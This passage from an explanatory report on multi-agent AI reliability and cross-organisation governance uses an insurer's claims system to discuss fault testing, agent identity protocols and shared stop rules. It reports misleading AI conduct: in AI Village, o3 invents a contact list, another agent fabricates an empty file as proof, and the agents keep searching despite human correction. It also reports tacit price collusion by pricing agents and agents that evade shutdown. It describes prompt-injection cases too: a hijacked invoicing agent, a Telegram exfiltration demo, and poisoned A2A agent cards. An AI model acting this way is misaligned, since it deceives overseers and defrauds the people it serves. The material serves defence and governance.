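Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of agents by comparing the predicted order of the test conditions, from least to most affected, with the measured order. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Direct regression, which relates the planted error directly to the final answer and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA predicted the size of the changes only slightly better, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26.

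The estimates also helped decide which agent should receive extra evidence. Compared with giving no agent retrieved documents, giving them to one agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Giving them to every agent was more accurate than REPA's choice with two of the three models, but used 1.7 to 1.8 times as many tokens. In the claims system, a similar test could show which agent would benefit most from seeing the original scan.

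Another result was that a false fact in material shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, while the same kind of error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Tests that plant errors in only one agent at a time can therefore greatly underestimate the damage from a bad shared database.

All three models came from the Qwen family, and the tasks were knowledge and reasoning questions with a fixed order of agents. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for agents that use tools or choose their own next step. REPA predicts how much the content changes, including changes that are corrections. The model that scored the changes was given details of the planted error, which may have influenced its scores even though it was instructed to ignore them. The insurer could use such predictions to choose which faults to test first,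 but would still have to count wrong payments.

### What fault tests miss

A list of faults contains only those somebody thought of, but records of real failures can add to it. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) classifies 385 faults drawn from 13,602 problem reports and code changes. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mixture of faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects, but describes the result as a stress test rather than a certification because public reports are a biased sample. Silent failures are probably the most under-reported because people don't notice them.

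Testers can also keep some faults secret from the designers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested its defence against 11 fault types, five of them written only after the defence was finished. The defence's consistency check still could not detect a service whose answers were false but consistent with one another. Automated search is another option, and *FLARE* (2026) used it to find 56 previously unknown failures in 16 multi-agent applications.

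Faults also occur together. The insurer's circuit breaker would have passed a test that only slowed the policy database, because the harm came when technicians replaced the slow database with an outdated copy. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since AgentChaos's 48 basic settings alone form 1,128 pairs. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) instead injects faults randomly at each tool step. If each step has a 10% chance of a fault, a ten-step task has a 26% chance of two or more.

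Attackers are harder to imitate, because they change their approach after each refusal. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had email, chat accounts, files and the ability to run commands. Some interactions were friendly and others hostile. The insurer needs both kinds of test, because a trial like this can uncover attacks that no fixed list contains but doesn't give a failure rate that can be compared from one version to the next.

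Test results can become invalid when the model changes, even if the new model is better. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a leading model modestly improved a general agent but made several specialised agents worse, apparently because their software suited the old model. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the exact model version with every decision and replaying stored fault scenarios at every update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends repeating the tests after changes to prompts or major changes to the documents a system uses.

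Model providers sometimes change a model without notice, so the insurer also needs tests on a fixed schedule. Amazon Web Services' *Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends injecting faults at least once a month, blocking any new version that handles failures worse than the last one, and adding failures from real operation to the tests. The insurer could start with the failure involving last year's copy of the policy database.

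## What changes when the agents belong to different organisations?

The insurer can test its own agents this way, but not those of other companies. Suppose it starts paying roofers directly. After a repair, the roofer's agent sends an invoice, and the insurer's agents check it and pay. An attacker then hijacks the agent of a roofer who works for 30 insurers, and all 30 receive invoices with the attacker's bank details.

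The insurer can do much less about the roofer's hijacked agent than about one of its own. The insurer's logs show the invoice arriving, but not the text that hijacked the agent. It can cancel the tokens it issued, but not the roofer's login to an accounting service. It can ask for a payment back, but other people have to cooperate for it to get the money. Even if it stops its own agents, the roofer's agent keeps billing the other 29 insurers.

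Paying only into accounts on file would protect this insurer's money, but roofers sometimes change banks, so someone has to decide when to accept a new account number.

### Three tiers of control

Reid and colleagues, who wrote their August 2026 report at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, sort systems by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them. Each tier keeps the failures of the one before and adds its own:

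| Tier | Example | Failures it adds | Controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The insurer's own six agents | Spreading errors, data leaks between users, helper agents that keep running after their parent stops | Structured handoffs, narrow permissions, full logs, a shutdown that reaches every helper | The organisation |
| Several organisations share a framework | Approved roofers on a claims platform | Conflicting definitions, unauthorised deals, deceptive bargaining, price collusion, mass reactions | Common definitions, shared identities and logs, joint tests, cooling-off periods | Each organisation for its own agents, and the members or a platform operator for the rest |
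| Open environment | Any agent that contacts the insurer over the web | One agent posing as many, poisoned public tools, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown | Distrust of every outside agent, limits on exposure, public identity and reputation services | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary groups, standards bodies or governments for the rest |

A single operator can ban an agent that misleads others, as happened in AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several AI companies. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list while four agents were planning an event. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list. The operator eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false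 information. A ban like this comes late and has no effect on other platforms.

In a shared framework, a contract sets the rules and common software enforces some of them. Even with a fixed message format, the two sides can interpret a message differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on March 7, but the supplier prepares 18 crates for July 3. The roofer and the insurer could disagree in the same way about whether "total" includes sales tax.

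Some failures in this tier benefit the companies whose agents cause them. Agents that set prices may learn, without exchanging messages, that price cuts only provoke matching cuts. The report cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after those sellers adopted pricing software. The software did not use language-model agents. Sellers have little reason to stop this behaviour, so the marketplace has to look for it across all of them.

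Members can also test their agents together in a shared copy of the system. Without one, the insurer would have to build its own imitation of the roofer's agent, and the test would be only as accurate as the insurer's guesses about how that agent works.

Even counting the participants in an open environment is difficult. Security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. With an average of almost 90 agents per owner, 90 good reviews of a roofer could come from one person. Agents also write a growing share of public tools. Among tools for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

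Much of the evidence for failures in the two outer tiers comes from simulations or older kinds of software. In several of the commercial examples, such as negotiations with suppliers, one side was still human in mid-2026.

### Changing tier without noticing

An insurer's system can move into another tier without the insurer changing anything. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers gains an outside agent as soon as a customer uses an AI browser or personal assistant. The insurer may still believe it governs every agent involved. If the customer has logged in and can be held to the terms of use, the system is now in the shared-framework tier. Otherwise it is in an open environment.

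The insurer's tests can become invalid when agents submit claims. A person whose claim is refused might rephrase it once or twice, while an agent could try hundreds of versions overnight. A separate channel for agents would help only with those that identify themselves, and capable agents increasingly pass the puzzles that websites use to keep them out.

The insurer's agent can also leave its tier. If it follows a link from the roofer's agent to continue the conversation elsewhere, it could end up outside the agreed rules and logs. In a demonstration by Zenity Labs, injected text made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker over Telegram. Ordinary code that enforces a list of permitted connections would block that step.

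It is safest to assume that any visitor to the upload page may be a hostile agent. The reading agent can still accept documents from anyone because it has so little authority. An agent that negotiates repairs with unknown firms would need much more authority, so it would also need a way to find out who it is dealing with.

### What the roofer's agent has to prove

Suppose the roofer's agent bills $8,400 for claim 5127, of which the insurer owes $7,400 after the deductible. Before it pays, the insurer needs answers to four questions:

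| Question | Possible proof | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent sent the invoice? | A signature from the agent's secret key | Who controls the key |
| On whose behalf does it act? | A credential that names both the roofer and the agent | Whether someone has hijacked the agent |
| What may it do? | A narrow token that allows one invoice for this claim but no change of bank account | Whether the roofer did the work |
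| Who bears the loss if the invoice is wrong? | A contract, and records that both companies have signed | Whether the records are true |

An agent's authority can change during a task. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. Inside one company, staff could cancel the order, but here the seller can rely on the deal and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before committing would have prevented the problem, and a cooling-off period would have left time to correct it.

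A valid signature cannot settle who bears the loss. If an attacker hijacks the roofer's agent without stealing its key, the false invoice carries a valid signature, and the roofer can truthfully say that nobody at the firm approved it. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that industry groups told the US government they want records that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. Such records would help to establish the facts, but the companies still need a rule for dividing the loss. One option is to make the roofer liable until it reports the hijacking, and to give the insurer a short period to act on the report, after which the insurer is liable for anything it pays.

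### What the protocols and standards supply

Two protocols, MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), now cover much of the communication. A2A connects independent agents to one another. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that both protocols have belonged to the same industry foundation since August 2026. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

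Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that states what it can do and where to send it work. The insurer's agent would read the roofer's card before sending anything. This is risky because an attacker can copy a card and change only the address, or hide instructions in its description. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide on the foundation's website, how version 1.0 detects altered cards. The roofer's software puts the card into a standard form and signs it, and the insurer's software checks the signature. The check fails if the card has changed since it was signed.

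The insurer has to decide separately whether the key belongs to a company it should deal with, because the signature doesn't show this. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the agent is safe or reliable, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out.

A2A also lets an agent pause a task when it needs a credential or a person's approval. If the roofer's agent needs permission for extra work, the request can pass through the insurer's agents to a claims handler. Pausing the task doesn't grant permission, and permission given during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. Credentials should travel by a separate route, or every agent along the chain could read them.

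Ghumare also notes that A2A has no standard directory of agents and no common definitions of their skills, and that payment needs a separate protocol. Notices about a task can arrive more than once, so the insurer still needs its own protection against paying twice. Version 1.0 changed the message format so that older software cannot read it, but the official software kits have a compatibility mode. This helps the insurer, which cannot make every roofer upgrade on the same day.

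According to Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)*, MCP's specification of July 28, 2026 no longer requires servers to keep track of a session in its core functions, and it adds an extension for long-running tasks. These changes make it easier to run long jobs through outside tools, but they don't establish whether the roofer approved an invoice.

Older identity standards fill some of the gaps. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them. It names OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, as usable foundations. Rich Authorization Requests can describe a permission in detail, such as one that covers a single invoice for a single claim. Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to carry the limits of a permission along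 a chain of agents.

Customers' agents are harder to identify. Many people give an agent their password, so the insurer can't tell whether the customer or the agent is logged in. NIST notes that work on credentials linking agents to their users is at an early stage, and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

NIST has not yet produced finished guidance on any of this. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible project on the subject. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and still invites more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page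 uses where the paper had "AI".)

### Incident reports and common stop rules

If one insurer discovers the false invoices at 10:10, a quick report could protect the other 29. The report has to identify the roofer's agent in a way that all of them recognise, which is one reason shared identities matter. It also has to reach software that can hold payments, because an insurer that receives it by email the next morning gains little.

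However, companies have reasons not to disclose failures. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly contain failures that have already become public, while those that companies catch internally go unreported. A contract can require members to report these too. It should also protect roofers against false reports, which a competitor could use to get an honest firm cut off from the platform. Holding a roofer's payments for an hour while someone phones the firm does less harm than removing it.

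A shared stop rule can work in stages. The platform might first hold invoices with new bank details, then suspend the agent that sent them, and pause all payments only if the problem appears at many roofers. The members have to agree in advance who can order each step, what happens to unfinished tasks and who restarts the system. In an open environment, nobody has clear authority to order such a stop across platforms, and Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's business.

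Stock markets offer a precedent. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value and mostly recovered within the hour. Automated trading contributed to the crash. A five-second pause in one futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices there began to recover. Many shares kept falling on other exchanges, a few to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices, and regulators introduced pauses that applied to a share on every exchange at once.

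Agents could cause a similar rush elsewhere. If thousands of customers' agents switch to the cheapest insurer at the same moment, that insurer may raise its price, causing the agents to all switch to the next cheapest. A compulsory delay before each switch would slow the rush.

The comparison is weaker for false invoices. An exchange sees every order in its own market and knows which member sent it, and a sudden fall in price is easy to measure. False invoices may look normal one by one, and no single operator sees them all. In 2010 the exchanges could cancel trades before money and shares changed hands, but a roofer may already have bought materials or started work. A short pause in trading does little harm compared with stopping payments to people who need a roof repaired. Stock exchanges publish the price falls that trigger a halt. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers secret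 when agents draw on a shared resource, so the agents can't stay just below the limit, but secrecy makes it harder for members to prepare for a stop.

### Central rules or voluntary standards?

A central operator is well placed to order a halt or settle a dispute, because both require one decision that binds everyone. It can also refuse entry to agents without an accountable owner. In Australia, Mastercard's Agent Pay already lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase. But an operator's rules bind only its members, its failure can stop all of them, and it may favour its own business. If large suppliers adopt incompatible standards, companies may find it hard to switch.

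Decentralised arrangements can cover companies that would never accept a shared operator. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites, became nearly universal without any power to make websites use it. Reid and colleagues see it as the closest model for agent identity, but nobody has built an equivalent for agents. A website certificate shows who controls an address but not whether the owner is honest, and an agent's credential would have the same limit.

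Withdrawing credentials is also harder without a central authority that everyone checks. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly, which suits a task of a few minutes better than an agent that runs for months. Reputation scores could help, but only if a dishonest agent can't escape a bad score by registering again under a new name.

Research on shared resources such as fisheries gives some reason for optimism about decentralised control of agents. Users have sustained these resources for long periods with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated violations. But escalating penalties work only if the group can recognise repeat offenders, so agents would need lasting identities.

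The insurer can use both approaches. Regular roofers can join a platform with a contract, verified bank details and a common stop rule. A roofer outside the platform can present a credential based on a voluntary standard and send an invoice, but before the first payment an employee should call the firm on a number obtained from an independent source.
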